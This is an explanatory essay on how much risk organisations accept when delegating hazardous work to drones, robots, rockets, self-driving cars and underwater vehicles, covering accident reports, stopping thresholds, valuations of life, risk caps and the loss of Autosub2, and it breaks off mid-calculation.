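# How much risk to accept when hazardous work is delegated to automated systems

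## What is decided when a hazardous task is handed to a machine

Organisations hand hazardous work to machines so that people can stay out of danger. Robots disarm bombs, drones inspect mine tunnels after blasting, and unmanned submarines survey the water beneath sea ice. The organisations must then decide how much risk they will accept of losing the machine, and how much risk of it harming people. Much of the experience with these decisions comes from underwater vehicles, drones, rockets, road vehicles and military systems.

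### A drone with a failing battery

Suppose a drone is photographing a factory chimney when its battery begins to fail. It can crash-land in the empty field below, which will probably wreck it and lose the photographs, or it can fly home across a busy road and perhaps land intact. If the battery gives out over the road, the drone will fall into traffic.

The operator is the person or organisation that runs the machine and decides when it may act, here a survey firm and its pilot. The owner bears the cost of losing the machine, and is often the operator but could be a hire company. The worker the drone spares is the steeplejack who would otherwise have climbed the chimney. The drivers on the road are third parties, whom the machine endangers although they have no part in the operation.

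A person can be close to the work and still be a third party. In December 2022 a survey drone sent to photograph a building site in Garstang, Lancashire, struck a worker there on the arm. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch counted the worker as an "uninvolved person" in its report *DJI Mavic 2 Enterprise Zoom* (2023), because the pilot had no control over what the worker did.

Three things can go wrong for these people. The owner can lose the machine, the operator can lose the mission (the photographs and the day's work), and somebody can get hurt. One loss can lead to another, since the steeplejack may have to climb the chimney after all if the mission fails. The losses also fall on different people. Ditching the machine means a fairly certain but modest loss for the owner, while flying it home exposes drivers, who gain nothing from the photographs, to an unlikely but far worse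 one. To compare the two, an operator needs a common measure, usually money, and putting a money value on harm is itself difficult.

Engineers who have ranked such outcomes place damage to the machine near the bottom. In *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV*, Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2021) studied a seven-kilogram drone meant to carry defibrillators across a city, and scored possible outcomes on the ground from one (no effect) to five (several deaths). Causing an accident among moving vehicles scored five, hitting a person four, and damaging the drone two, the same as a slight injury. Earlier programs for choosing an emergency landing site did not all follow this order. Guerin and colleagues found that some avoided transport routes, while others accepted flat surfaces as safe, including roads, which are good places to land if the aim is to keep the drone undamaged.

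The chimney case is invented, but something similar happened to a Surrey pilot in November 2024. His small drone was returning to base with a low battery when, according to the operator's account to the AAIB (2025), it pitched up steeply and stopped responding. It flew over a road, a fence and a football match in progress, then came down in a spectator stand without hitting anyone.

Ditching a drone can also be dangerous. *Safety assurance challenges for autonomous drones in Underground Mining Environments* (Ryan, Badyal and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone that inspects newly blasted tunnels, where falling rock makes it unsafe for anyone to go. A drone abandoned there could set off an explosion, because its lithium battery can overheat and ignite methane or coal dust. Someone would also have to enter the unsafe tunnel to retrieve it. Ryan and colleagues therefore ruled out landing on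 the spot and required the drone to return by itself. That mine has no equivalent of an empty field, and operators need to establish that a safe place to lose the machine exists before they rely on ditching it.

### How much of the task the machine takes over

Under remote control, a person controls the machine's actions from a distance over a communications link. Bomb disposal is the standard example. The British government's announcement *New bomb disposal robots for the British Army* (2024) describes the T4, a tracked robot of just over 100 kg with a manipulator arm. Its operator can unzip a bag or open a glove box from a safe distance, with a sense of touch through the controls. If the bomb explodes, the blast hits the robot instead of the operator, who still makes all the choices.

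Under supervised autonomy, the machine chooses and carries out actions while a human watches and can approve or halt them. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes this mode in a contest, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, in which robots explored underground spaces. One human supervisor at a base station followed a shared map and assigned tasks to the robots, and each robot carried out its own. If a robot needed help, the supervisor could send it towards an unexplored area or, as a last resort, mark a point on the map and leave the robot to find a way there.

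A fully autonomous machine performs its task without human intervention and adapts to conditions. *Safety Inspections and Gas Monitoring in Hazardous Mining Areas Shortly After Blasting* describes a drone that did this in an underground mine. About 40 minutes after a real blast, it planned its own route, located itself on a known map and measured the gas. The white paper *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021) distinguishes this kind of autonomy from automatic behaviour, such as a thermostat reacting to temperature by a fixed rule, which it does not count as a decision.

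Real machines mix these modes. The CERBERUS supervisor began the contest by telling each robot where to go and how to get there, then moved towards coordination in later rounds. A human pilots Ryan and colleagues' mine drone until commands stop arriving, and then the drone flies itself. Designers can also split the work by function. In *Evaluation of a Skill-based Control Architecture for a Visual Inspection-oriented Aerial Platform* (2020), the drone handles its own safety while the user handles the inspection.

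Dividing a task between a human and a machine goes wrong when the human misjudges what the machine covers. In May 2026 a pilot surveying high-voltage lines in Sutton, south London, steered a drone by its camera view and relied on its automatic obstacle avoidance. That system is not designed to detect power lines, and the drone hit one. The AAIB (2026) based its account largely on the pilot's report and did not investigate further, so the account is weak evidence about causes. Still, calling the flight "remotely controlled" would leave out the automatic obstacle avoidance on which its safety depended.

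### Acting and holding back

In every mode, the machine at some point either goes ahead or is held back by a person or safety device, and either choice can be wrong.

| | Going ahead would do no harm | Going ahead would do harm |
|---|---|---|
| The machine goes ahead | Right: it finishes the task | Wrong: a missed stop, and people or property suffer |
| Somebody or something holds it back | Wrong: a false stop, at the cost of the mission and perhaps the machine | Right: the operator gives up the mission or the machine and prevents the harm |

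A false stop means stopping or destroying a machine that was working properly. A missed stop means failing to stop a machine that goes on to do harm. Ditching the chimney drone when it has enough charge to get home is a false stop, and letting it fly on until it drops onto the road is a missed stop. Nobody knows at the time which column of the table applies. Often nobody finds out afterwards either, because a drone at the bottom of a lake gives no evidence of how much further it could have flown. Records tend to undercount false stops because missed stops are the ones that leave victims and accident reports.

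An accident at a rowing regatta at Henley-on-Thames in June 2022 was a missed stop, and it shows how reducing one of the two errors can increase the other. A 28 kg camera drone gave a low-battery warning about 250 metres upriver, and its pilot flew it back towards the pontoon he was working from. When it was almost overhead, at about 50 metres, it lost power and fell onto a boat carrying six people. One of its batteries came to rest between two passengers, but nobody was hurt. The manufacturer had set the warning to come on at 44 volts. The pilot had lowered it to 42 based on his own experience, and the AAIB's *Freefly Systems Inc. Alta X* (2023) concluded that he might have landed safely if he had left the setting alone.

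His reasoning had some basis. The manufacturer regarded 44 volts as conservative for light loads, and knew of operators who flew the bare aircraft, at 10.4 kg, for about 15 minutes after the voltage fell below that level. For them, landing at 44 volts would have been unnecessary. But with a heavy camera slung underneath, a warning at 42 volts came too late. Moving a threshold up or down reduces one of these errors but increases the other. To reduce both, the operator needs better information, such as how fast this battery is draining under this load.

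The Garstang accident is hard to place in the table because the stop itself may have caused the collision. The drone registered a critically low battery and began an automatic landing that the pilot could not cancel. It then flew erratically, did not respond to his steering and struck the worker, who was not injured. Afterwards the battery's gauge showed 50–75% charge and a repair shop found no defect. If the in-flight reading was wrong, the landing was a false stop that ended in a collision. But the AAIB could not determine the cause, and a drone that does not respond to its controls is not working properly. The pilot could have stopped earlier with less risk. During checks at head height the indicated charge had dropped quickly from 95% to 88%, and the AAIB thought he might have considered abandoning the flight then.

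Holding back has another drawback when the machine's job is to remove a danger. If a bomb-disposal robot stops halfway, the bomb is still live, and the operator must count any harm it may do as a consequence of stopping.

### Probability, severity and exposure

Engineers describe the risk of harm with three quantities. Probability is the chance that something fails. Exposure is how many people the failure could harm, and how long they are at risk. Severity is how badly it would hurt them. An operator can try to reduce each quantity separately, and reducing one may not change the others.

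The AAIB estimated that the drone that fell at Henley had about 13,700 joules of energy, while Australian research found that a blow to the head of more than 120 joules causes severe damage. The operator's risk assessment initially rated a loss of battery power as catastrophic and unacceptable, then lowered it to low risk because of precautions that included checking the voltage before take-off. The pilot could not recall making that check. He had planned to change the batteries after every third flight but was on the sixth since the last change, and nobody had told the camera operator or the observer what voltage was too low. The crew were probably not following the procedure that morning that had justified the low rating.

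The difference between exposure and severity is clearest when a drone flies over a busy road. European regulators judge drone flights using a procedure called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA. *Risk Assessment for Autonomous Landing in Urban Environments using Semantic Segmentation* (2024) explains that SORA places flights over ground the operator controls in the lowest class of ground risk and flights over gatherings in the highest. It then gives credit for measures that reduce the number of people at risk or the energy that reaches them. A parachute reduces the energy. In Guerin and colleagues' scoring, it lowers the severity of hitting a pedestrian from four to two but leaves the busy road at five, because a drone landing gently on a windscreen can still cause a pile-up. Reducing the risk there means keeping the drone away from the road.

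The same danger also looks different to one person than to a whole population. Take some invented figures. A drone fails on one flight in 1,000, always while passing over a street where 50 people are about, and each of them then has a 1 in 500 chance of serious injury. For any one person the risk per flight is

1/1,000 × 1/500 = 1 in 500,000.

Summed over all 50 people, the risk is 1 in 10,000. This is the flight's expected casualties, the average number of people seriously injured or killed per flight if the operator repeated it many times.

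If the operator flies 200 times a year over the same 50 people, each of them runs a yearly risk of 1 in 2,500. If every flight crosses a different street with a different 50 people, each person's yearly risk is 1 in 500,000. Expected casualties are 0.02 a year in both cases. Varying the route is fairer to the people who live under it but does not reduce expected casualties, so an operator who tracks only individual risk or only expected casualties can miss a relevant difference. Ten accidents that kill one person each also have the same total as one accident that kills ten, though many people regard the second as worse.

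### Where the danger goes

The first argument for delegating hazardous work is that it protects workers. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* asks developers to prioritize automating tasks that may harm operators or users, even where that costs more. Military buyers make a similar argument. In *AI-powered drones to detect explosive threats and protect military personnel*, a British Army officer says that drones that find landmines "will remove people from the explosive hazard". The trial behind this statement used replica mines, so it tested detection but could not measure how many injuries the drones would prevent.

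Handing a hazardous task to a machine removes one danger but may create another. The University of York's *Evaluating risks and benefits of RAS operation*, guidance on robotics and autonomous systems, says that whoever approves such a machine should justify the trade-off between the danger removed and the danger created, taking account of the uncertainty in both estimates. Its entry for practical guidance on how to do so reads "To be determined". In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) similarly say that the mine-inspection work aims both to get people out of the hazardous place and to make sure that the machine adds no unacceptable risk of its own.

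How hard it is to decide how much risk to accept depends largely on who else is nearby. *Principles* deals with sites such as radioactive or toxic facilities, where it says a faulty robot is likely to harm mainly the workers who use it. Those workers also benefit from the robot. Over a public street, the people at risk are not the ones who benefit. DroneXL (2026) reported that a police drone weighing about four kilograms struck an overhead cable in Kent, fell and injured a child.

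In an invented example, the steeplejack's climb carries a 1 in 5,000 chance of serious injury, and a drone flight over the street causes an expected 1 casualty per 10,000 flights. Sending the drone halves the expected harm, but it also moves all the remaining risk from a trained worker who was paid to take it to passers-by who may not know the drone is there. The harm is halved only if one flight replaces each climb. A firm that used to inspect its chimney once a year may find it convenient to send the drone every week, and 52 flights carry 26 times the expected casualties of the single climb they replaced.

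## Weighing a lost machine against an injured person

The worse a missed stop would be compared with a false stop, the less sure an operator should need to be that a machine has gone wrong before stopping it.

### The threshold for stopping

Imagine that an uncrewed rocket worth $60m is in flight when tracking data suggest it is errant, meaning off course or out of control. A safety officer has seconds to decide on a flight abort, which means cutting thrust or destroying the rocket to protect people.

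Let p be the probability that the rocket is errant, V the cost of stopping a healthy rocket, and H the expected harm from failing to stop an errant one. Destroying the rocket is a mistake only if it is healthy, so the expected cost of stopping is (1 − p)V. Letting it fly is a mistake only if it is errant, so the expected cost of flying on is pH. Stopping is cheaper when

pH > (1 − p)V, or equivalently p > V/(V + H).

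If V and H are equal, the officer should stop the rocket once it is more likely errant than healthy. The threshold rises with the value of the rocket and falls with the number of people underneath.

The officer finds H by multiplying the conditional expected casualties (the average number of casualties, assuming the failure has already happened) by a price per casualty. For that price, the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives $14.2m per death prevented, in 2025 terms. Casualties include serious injuries as well as deaths, so using this price for all of them overstates H and makes the officer quicker to stop.

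Over sparsely populated land, an errant rocket might cause 0.01 expected casualties. H is then $142,000, and the threshold is 60/60.142, or about 0.998, so the officer should wait for near certainty before acting. Over a crowded district with 20 expected casualties, H is $284m and the threshold is 60/344, or about 0.17, so the same officer with the same rocket should act at a probability of about one in six.

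The result for the sparsely populated land is hard to accept. Suppose the officer is 99% sure that the rocket is out of control. Stopping it has an expected cost of $600,000, because of the 1% chance of wasting $60m. Letting it run has an expected cost of about $141,000. On cost alone, the officer should let the rocket keep flying, even though it is almost certainly out of control and has roughly a 1 in 100 chance of seriously hurting someone. Making that choice on 1,000 such occasions would lead to about ten casualties on average.

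The threshold also depends on what the machine is worth. If a $10,000 drone posed the same danger to the same people, its operator should stop it once suspicion reaches about 7%. The people below would be much safer under the cheaper machine, even though they gain nothing from the value of the expensive one.

The formula assumes that an errant machine is already a write-off, so destroying it costs nothing extra. That is reasonable for a tumbling rocket but not for a drone that might drift into a field and land intact. If stopping costs V whether or not the machine is errant, the condition becomes pH > V, and an owner who compares only prices would never stop a machine worth more than H, even if the fault were certain. The formula also assumes that stopping hurts nobody. Where wreckage could fall on people, the operator has to add that harm to the cost of stopping.

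Organisations have three main ways of comparing the loss of a machine with an injury to a person. They can grade both on one severity table, put a price on both, or cap the harm to people and consider the machine only when choosing among options that stay within the cap.

### One severity table for people and equipment

The US military's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882, uses the same severity categories for deaths, injuries and financial losses. Engineers combine the category with a probability to rank each hazard and decide who must deal with it. The current edition is 882E with Change 1. The US Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists it as active, and a supplement issued by the US Air Force (2026) in May still refers to 882E. Change 1 added the reduction of harm to civilians, according to a US Department of Defense presentation.

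Standards for road vehicles differ on whether to count property damage as harm. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares their definitions. ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions in road vehicles generally, defines harm as injury to people. UL 4600, written for autonomous vehicles, counts any substantial loss, from damaged property or an injured animal to a human death. An engineer following only the ISO definition would leave a wrecked but empty car out of the risk calculation.

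A shared table is quick to use, needs no exact estimate of either loss, and makes engineers examine equipment failures they might otherwise overlook because nobody was nearby. Its categories are also the same for every owner, so a rich firm cannot argue that its losses deserve a higher grade than anyone else's.

But the table still puts a price on life. If a death and a sum of money share a category, someone has judged them comparable, usually without having to defend the figure. The categories are also coarse. If the top one covers any death and any financial loss above a set amount, the loss of a $60m rocket, one death and twenty deaths can all receive the same grade. The table then doesn't distinguish the sparsely populated land from the crowded district, which is the difference that matters most to the safety officer.

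Guerin and colleagues gave a damaged drone and a slight injury equal scores, but that does not make the two losses interchangeable. An operator who took the scores literally would be indifferent between wrecking the drone and bruising a passer-by. The scale works for ranking hazards while designing a drone, but an operator in mid-flight needs to know which loss to accept.

### A price on life

The value of a statistical life is the amount an authority will spend to prevent one expected death, not a price for killing a particular person. A safety measure that reduces the yearly risk of death by 1 in 10,000 for each of 10,000 people prevents one expected death a year. The American figure is $14.2m, so the measure is worth up to $14.2m a year, or $1,420 per person.

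The main argument for a price is consistency. An authority that spends $50m to prevent a death in one place while refusing to spend $1m in another could save more people with the same money. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), similarly argues that cost-benefit analysis, by measuring all costs and benefits in money, lets inspectors compare safety measures consistently and makes the decision more transparent. A stated price also lets an owner's critics see the figure and dispute it.

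HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost to society of a fatal workplace injury at £2.264m in 2025 prices, of which £1.694m is for the loss of life itself and the rest is financial. At an assumed $1.30 to the pound, the total is about $2.9m, roughly a fifth of the American figure. The two agencies build their figures differently, but an operator could cite good authority for either. In the crowded district, using the British figure instead of the American one raises the stopping threshold from 0.17 to 0.50.

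American agencies have also disagreed about what value to assign to different people's lives. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission decided to value the life of anyone under 18 at twice that of an adult, or up to about $26m, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. The commission withdrew the policy in February 2026. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist Kip Viscusi, who had told the commission that its approach had "no sound rationale". Under the policy, an analyst assessing the risk from a falling drone would have doubled H over a school playground.

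A threshold quoted to three decimal places can therefore look more precise than it is. Besides the price, the number of people below is uncertain, and so is whether the machine is errant. HSE recommends testing how much a result changes when the inputs change, particularly when a firm uses the analysis to argue that it need not do more. For the rocket, such a test would show that the answer barely changes over sparsely populated land but depends heavily on the price over the crowded district.

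Prices also protect people poorly if the owner counts only its own costs. By HSE's figures, a fatal workplace accident costs the employer about £111,000 and the individual and family about £2m. Those figures are for workers, and a bystander's claim could cost a firm much more or less. Still, an owner that used £111,000 instead of the full cost would let the rocket fly over the crowded district until it was about 95% sure of a fault. To prevent this, regulation or liability for the harm has to make the owner count the full social cost.

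### Weighting the scales towards safety

British law deliberately weights the comparison in favour of safety. Under the test of gross disproportion, which comes from the 1949 case *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a firm may refuse a safety measure only if the burden of adopting it far outweighs the benefit. In the passage that HSE quotes, the judge described the owner weighing the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. If the two are roughly equal, the owner has to adopt the measure.

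HSE has never set a formula for how much disproportion counts as gross, but its inspectors have rules of thumb. Its nuclear inspectors start from figures given to an inquiry into the Sizewell B power station in 1987. For risks to workers, a measure may have to cost three times its benefit before a firm can refuse it. For risks to the public, the multiplier is 2 where the risk is low and 10 where it is high. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* divides the cost of a measure by its benefit and compares the result with the multiplier.

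The same arithmetic applies to flight aborts, although HSE did not design these multipliers for them. Destroying the rocket is a safety measure with an expected cost of (1 − p)V and an expected benefit of pH. With a multiplier d, the officer must destroy the rocket unless the cost exceeds d times the benefit, so the threshold becomes V/(V + dH). For the $60m rocket, this gives the following results.

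| Price of one casualty | Threshold with 0.01 expected casualties | Threshold with 20 expected casualties |
|---|---|---|
| American price, $14.2m | 0.998 | 0.17 |
| British price, about $2.9m | 0.9995 | 0.50 |
| British price with a multiplier of 2 | 0.999 | 0.34 |
| British price with a multiplier of 10 | 0.995 | 0.09 |

The multiplier of 10 lowers the suspicion at which the officer should stop a rocket over the crowded district from 50% to 9%. It changes almost nothing over the sparsely populated land, where the rocket is worth hundreds of times the expected harm. Even at the American price, a multiplier between 2 and 10 is too small there, because it would have to exceed 400 before the officer stopped a rocket that was as likely to be errant as healthy.

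HSE does not allow a firm to use cost-benefit analysis as its only argument, or to undermine existing standards and good practice with it. If good practice in an industry is to destroy vehicles that go off course, an owner in Britain could not avoid doing so by showing that the land below was nearly empty.

### A fixed cap on harm

With a cap, the operator first limits the risk to people and only then tries to save the machine. Suppose that continuing a flight may never carry more than 0.001 expected casualties. If N is the conditional expected casualties, the officer must stop the flight once pN exceeds 0.001, whatever the rocket is worth. The threshold for p is 10% over the sparsely populated land, where N is 0.01, and 1 in 20,000 over the crowded district, where N is 20.

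That independence is the main attraction, because people under the flight path get the same protection from a $60m rocket as from a $10,000 drone. An owner cannot get permission to endanger them by building a more expensive machine. The approach also does not require anyone to put a price on their lives. Regulators use it when they set legal caps on the risk from rocket launches.

Another reason for the cap is that people exposed to an autonomous machine may not have agreed to their share of the risk, as Menon and Alexander (2018) point out in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*. They add that civilians near a military system may not even know it is there. A publicly agreed cap sets the limit before any owner has a particular machine to save, though it is not the same as individual consent.

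A stricter principle would put people ahead of property in every case. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving gave human life priority over damage to property and animals. If that priority applied regardless of probability, it would ground every drone, because every flight has a small chance of injuring someone and the owner could avoid that risk by not flying. A cap on the risk of injury keeps people ahead of property but allows small risks.

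The strongest objection to a cap is its potential cost. At the 10% threshold over sparsely populated land, destroying the rocket has an expected cost of $54m and prevents 0.001 expected casualties. That is $54 billion per casualty prevented, about 3,800 times the American value of a statistical life. At the department's rate, spending $54m on road safety would prevent nearly four deaths. But an owner that saves its rocket is unlikely to spend the money on road safety, and the people below would have no say if it did. The objection is stronger when a government owns the machine, because the same treasury may be paying for both the machine and road safety.

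Someone also has to choose the cap. DNV, a Norwegian risk-management company, observes in *Risk criteria* (2017) that organisations use different values and that technical advice can guide the choice but cannot determine it. A cap that is too low leads to healthy machines being destroyed or useful work being stopped, while one that is too high officially permits avoidable injuries. A cap on the risk of each flight also does not limit the total risk over a year if the operator keeps adding flights.

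A bare cap also gives the operator no reason to reduce a risk that is already just below it, even when the fix is cheap. DNV describes a common solution with three regions. Risks above an upper limit are unacceptable, those below a lower limit are acceptable, and between the two the operator should look for further reductions. In that middle region, British law requires a reduction unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For the rocket, the upper limit would require an abort over sparsely populated land even though the price comparison favours flying on. Below that limit, the owner could still weigh the cost of better tracking or a safer route.

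This combination deals with the worst result of pricing and keeps its advantages. It suits third parties particularly well. Comparing costs is more acceptable when the person at risk is a worker who can refuse the job.

### When total harm falls but some people are worse off

Prices and caps on expected casualties are both limited because they add up harm regardless of who suffers it. This issue has received the most attention with self-driving cars, which many companies defend by arguing that they will kill fewer people than human drivers do.

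Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that lower net harm is necessary but not enough. They imagine vehicles that halve road deaths but kill only children getting on or off school buses. They also cite the researcher Noah Goodall's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. The public may reject it despite the net 900 lives saved, because the benefit goes to car occupants and the added harm to pedestrians. A 2020 European Commission report similarly holds that no category of road user should face more danger, even if the total falls.

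Some evidence from robotaxis supports this, though not conclusively. In *Redefining Safety*, Koopman and Widen note that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department happened around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. The Tenderloin is also one of the busiest places in the city for emergency calls, so robotaxis would meet more fire engines there even if they drove no worse than elsewhere. The reports concerned interference with the department's work, and nobody definitively showed that any of the incidents had injured anyone.

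Analysts who rely on net figures can also credit automation with safety gains that come from something else. Koopman and Widen describe a new car with automatic emergency braking that crashes less often than the average older car. With its self-driving system on, the car might be more dangerous than it would be with a human driver, yet still crash less often than the average older car. They call this a risk subsidy. To learn whether delegation itself reduces harm, an analyst has to compare the automated car with an equally well-equipped car driven by a person.

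The opposing argument is that concern about distribution leads to more deaths. Kalra and Groves argued in 2017 that regulators should allow automated vehicles once they are even modestly safer than human drivers, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect. If a fleet would cut deaths from 1,000 a year to 900, each year of delay results in 100 additional deaths. The people who would have survived are hard to identify, but they are as real as the pedestrians in Goodall's example. Public expectations could make the delay long. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 survey study in which people might tolerate vehicles four to five times as safe as human drivers, but broad acceptance would require a hundredfold improvement.

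Menon and Alexander point out that society already accepts this kind of risk transfer in compulsory vaccination, which lowers the overall number of deaths but harms a few vulnerable people. They conclude only that whoever makes such a transfer must justify it explicitly, not that every transfer is wrong. Vaccination differs from the robotaxi case in that most of the people who take the risk also benefit from the protection.

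Whether a transfer of risk is acceptable depends largely on whether the operator could avoid it. If a software change would stop cars from hitting children near school buses, saving lives overall does not excuse leaving it out. If no such change exists and the choice is between 900 extra deaths and a worse outcome for pedestrians, refusing the transfer outright is much harder to defend. Koopman and Widen's argument is strongest for patterns of harm that a company could fix at reasonable cost.

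They suggest a simple rule that once a machine is likely to hurt someone, it may try to reduce the harm but may not steer towards anyone who was not already in danger. A car would not be allowed to swerve away from a tree and into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers. The rule would also forbid the chimney drone from crossing the busy road to get home, since the drivers are safe as long as it comes down in the empty field. Following the rule would give up some lives that a full calculation might save, as the authors admit, but a designer can define and test it.

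### Sacrificing the machine

A design can put a machine's safety ahead of a person's without anyone noticing, even though few people would openly say that the machine matters more. Menon and Alexander discuss a self-driving car that keeps closer to a small car than to a lorry in the next lane. Human drivers often do this too. It lowers the risk to the automated car but moves risk onto the people in the smaller car, and the designers would have to justify that choice.

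In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, a paper on when machines should refuse orders, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that machines must accept damage to prevent human harm, so a self-driving car should wreck itself rather than hit a pedestrian. They would not let a user override a refusal that protects bystanders, because bystanders cannot consent to the risk. In an emergency, however, a user could override a refusal that protects only the machine. For instance, if a passenger needs a robot taxi to drive off-road, the danger to its suspension should not always be reason enough to refuse.

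They also give a reason for machines to protect themselves. A damaged machine cannot protect anyone, and an industrial robot running beyond its limits may endanger the workers around it. A rescue robot that can reach survivors in a collapsed building may be worth preserving for the people it has yet to reach. In the stopping formula, those people belong in V, alongside the price of the hardware. But the operator should say who they are and estimate how many there are. Otherwise, "the machine may be needed later" becomes an excuse for protecting an expensive asset. Slavkovik and colleagues also ask who has the right to risk damaging the machine, since a passenger who orders the taxi off-road does not pay for the repairs.

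Psychologists have tested whether people will give up a robot to save human lives. In a 2019 study in *Social Cognition*, Sari Nijssen and colleagues gave participants a moral dilemma in which a group of people would die unless the participant sacrificed one individual. According to the review article *Feeling with a robot*, that individual was a human, a human-like robot or a machine-like robot, and the experimenters varied whether the description made it sound human. Participants were less willing to sacrifice an individual described in human terms, whatever it looked like.

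Many participants who had read about a robot's supposed emotions said they would sacrifice injured humans to spare it, according to *Robot saved, people take the hit*, a release from LMU, the Munich university where one of the researchers worked. Radboud University's account, *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), likewise says that participants hesitated more when the robot seemed to have thoughts, experiences and pain. These dilemmas were imaginary, and trained operators might behave differently with real people in danger.

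Other experiments also found sympathy for robots. *Feeling with a robot* describes one in which people held a mallet over a robotic toy. The results suggested that a personal story about the toy could strengthen their emotional response to it. *The effect of conversation on altruism* describes another, by Riek and colleagues, in which participants watched films of robots being mistreated and then said which they would save in an earthquake. They felt more for the human-like robots and said they would take greater risks to save them. People may feel less of this sympathy when they are in danger themselves. In IO+'s interview *A ‘sweet’ robot?*, Nijssen said that a human appearance made adults distrust a robot when their own lives were at stake.

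An officer watching a rocket on a screen is unlikely to feel this kind of sympathy. It is more likely toward a robot that has a face, a name or a voice and works beside the person who may have to destroy it. The resulting reluctance delays the stop, as a higher V would, although the machine is worth no more to its owner. Markus Paulus, one of the researchers on the 2019 study, concluded that attempts to humanise robots should not go too far, because they could conflict with the robots' purpose of helping people.

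## Setting and checking an acceptable chance of losing the machine

A machine that fails under an Antarctic ice shelf endangers nobody, so its owner can consider the risk to the machine alone. Owners can express how much of that risk they will take as an acceptable probability of loss, which is the highest chance of losing the machine they will accept on a mission or campaign. Choosing this figure is easy, but checking whether a planned campaign stays within it is much harder, especially when the machine has returned from every previous mission and is about to work somewhere it has never been.

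### The loss of Autosub2

The National Oceanography Centre in Southampton designed and ran the Autosubs, a series of autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs), which are submarines that carry out surveys without a crew or pilot. On 16 February 2005 the centre lost Autosub2 beneath the Fimbulisen, an Antarctic ice shelf. Griffiths and Trembanis, in *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss*, place the vehicle under 250 metres of ice, about 15 km from the shelf's seaward edge.

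An ice shelf is the floating edge of a continental ice sheet. In open water, an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) in trouble can usually rise to the surface and transmit its position, but under a shelf it can do neither. *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV* (Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis, 2008) suggests that a remotely operated vehicle might reach an AUV stranded within a few hundred metres of the ice front. Further in, a team would have to know exactly where the AUV lay and drill down to it through the ice, at great expense.

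Nobody could recover Autosub2 to examine it. The board of inquiry attributed the loss to a technical failure aboard the vehicle but could not identify the cause (Strutt, 2006, *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*). Its two most important recommendations for later work were to develop a risk management strategy suited to a group that runs AUVs, and for the centre to analyse the reliability of its vehicles before future Autosub campaigns. Scientists already had funding to take the next vehicle, Autosub3, under another Antarctic ice shelf.

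### How the owner sets the limit

Gwyn Griffiths, of the centre, and Art Trembanis, of the University of Delaware, designed a process to meet the first recommendation. The owner first sets an acceptable probability of loss for the campaign. The scientist leading the campaign then lists the missions, with the distance each will cover in open water, under sea ice and under an ice shelf. The technical team calculates the probability of losing the vehicle during those missions. If the result is below the owner's limit, the campaign can go ahead. If it is above, the team repairs faults or changes the plan, and drops missions if nothing else works. The owner could also raise the limit.

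In *Towards a Risk Management Process for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, Griffiths and Trembanis also ask the team to verify its estimate even when the result is favourable, for example by running a proving campaign first.

The owner in this process is whoever is accountable for the vehicle. Brito and colleagues suggest the chief financial officer in a commercial firm, and the lead scientist where a research grant paid for the vehicle. For the Autosubs it was the centre's director. The limit depends on the vehicle's purchase and running costs, how much of its working life the owner has used, and the owner's appetite for risk. Griffiths and Trembanis also allow for a judgement about how important the campaign is.

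A simplified example with invented figures shows how the money side can work. Suppose that losing a vehicle would cost its owner £3m. A campaign is worth £600,000 more than it costs to run, but only if the vehicle returns with its data. The owner breaks even when the probability of loss is

600,000/(600,000 + 3,000,000) = 1/6, or about 17%.

If years of use have reduced the vehicle's value to £1.5m, the break-even figure rises to about 29%. An ageing vehicle can therefore justify riskier missions, but only if its owner could do without it. An owner who would have to buy a new one to continue working still stands to lose £3m. Appetite for risk also matters because these figures are based on averages. An institute with ten vehicles can expect its gains and losses to even out over time, but an institute with one may have to close its programme after a single loss, so it would be wise to set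 its limit below the break-even figure.

The campaign that tested the process went to Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica in early 2009. Its scientists wanted to know how warm deep water flows beneath the glacier and how fast it melts the ice. They proposed a minimum set of missions, with three runs of 60 km under the ice shelf, and a desirable set with three further runs of 120 km. Each set had a second version in case sea ice lay in front of the glacier. The director accepted a 10% chance of loss for the minimum set and 20% for the desirable set, or 17% and 23% for the sea-ice versions.

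The director allowed a higher total risk for the larger plans, but those plans also contained more missions under ice, from three in the smallest to nine in the largest. Spread evenly over those missions, all four limits allow a risk of between 2.9% and 3.7% per mission. The director was therefore accepting about the same risk per mission and allowing more missions.

### From one mission to a campaign

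Small risks add up over a campaign. Suppose a vehicle has a 2% chance of being lost on each mission. Its chance of surviving ten missions is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 0.82, so the chance of losing it is about 18%. An owner who will accept a 20% chance of loss over ten missions can allow only about 2.2% on each.

This calculation assumes that the missions are independent, which they often are not. A worn bearing that the team fails to notice will get worse with each mission, while inspecting and repairing the vehicle after each run may make later missions safer than the first. The 18% figure is a reasonable guide when the team has no particular reason to expect either effect.

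### What a spotless record can show

An owner might hope to check the 2% by looking at the vehicle's record. Say it has completed 30 missions without a loss. If the true probability of loss on each mission is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^30. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with it, statisticians set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

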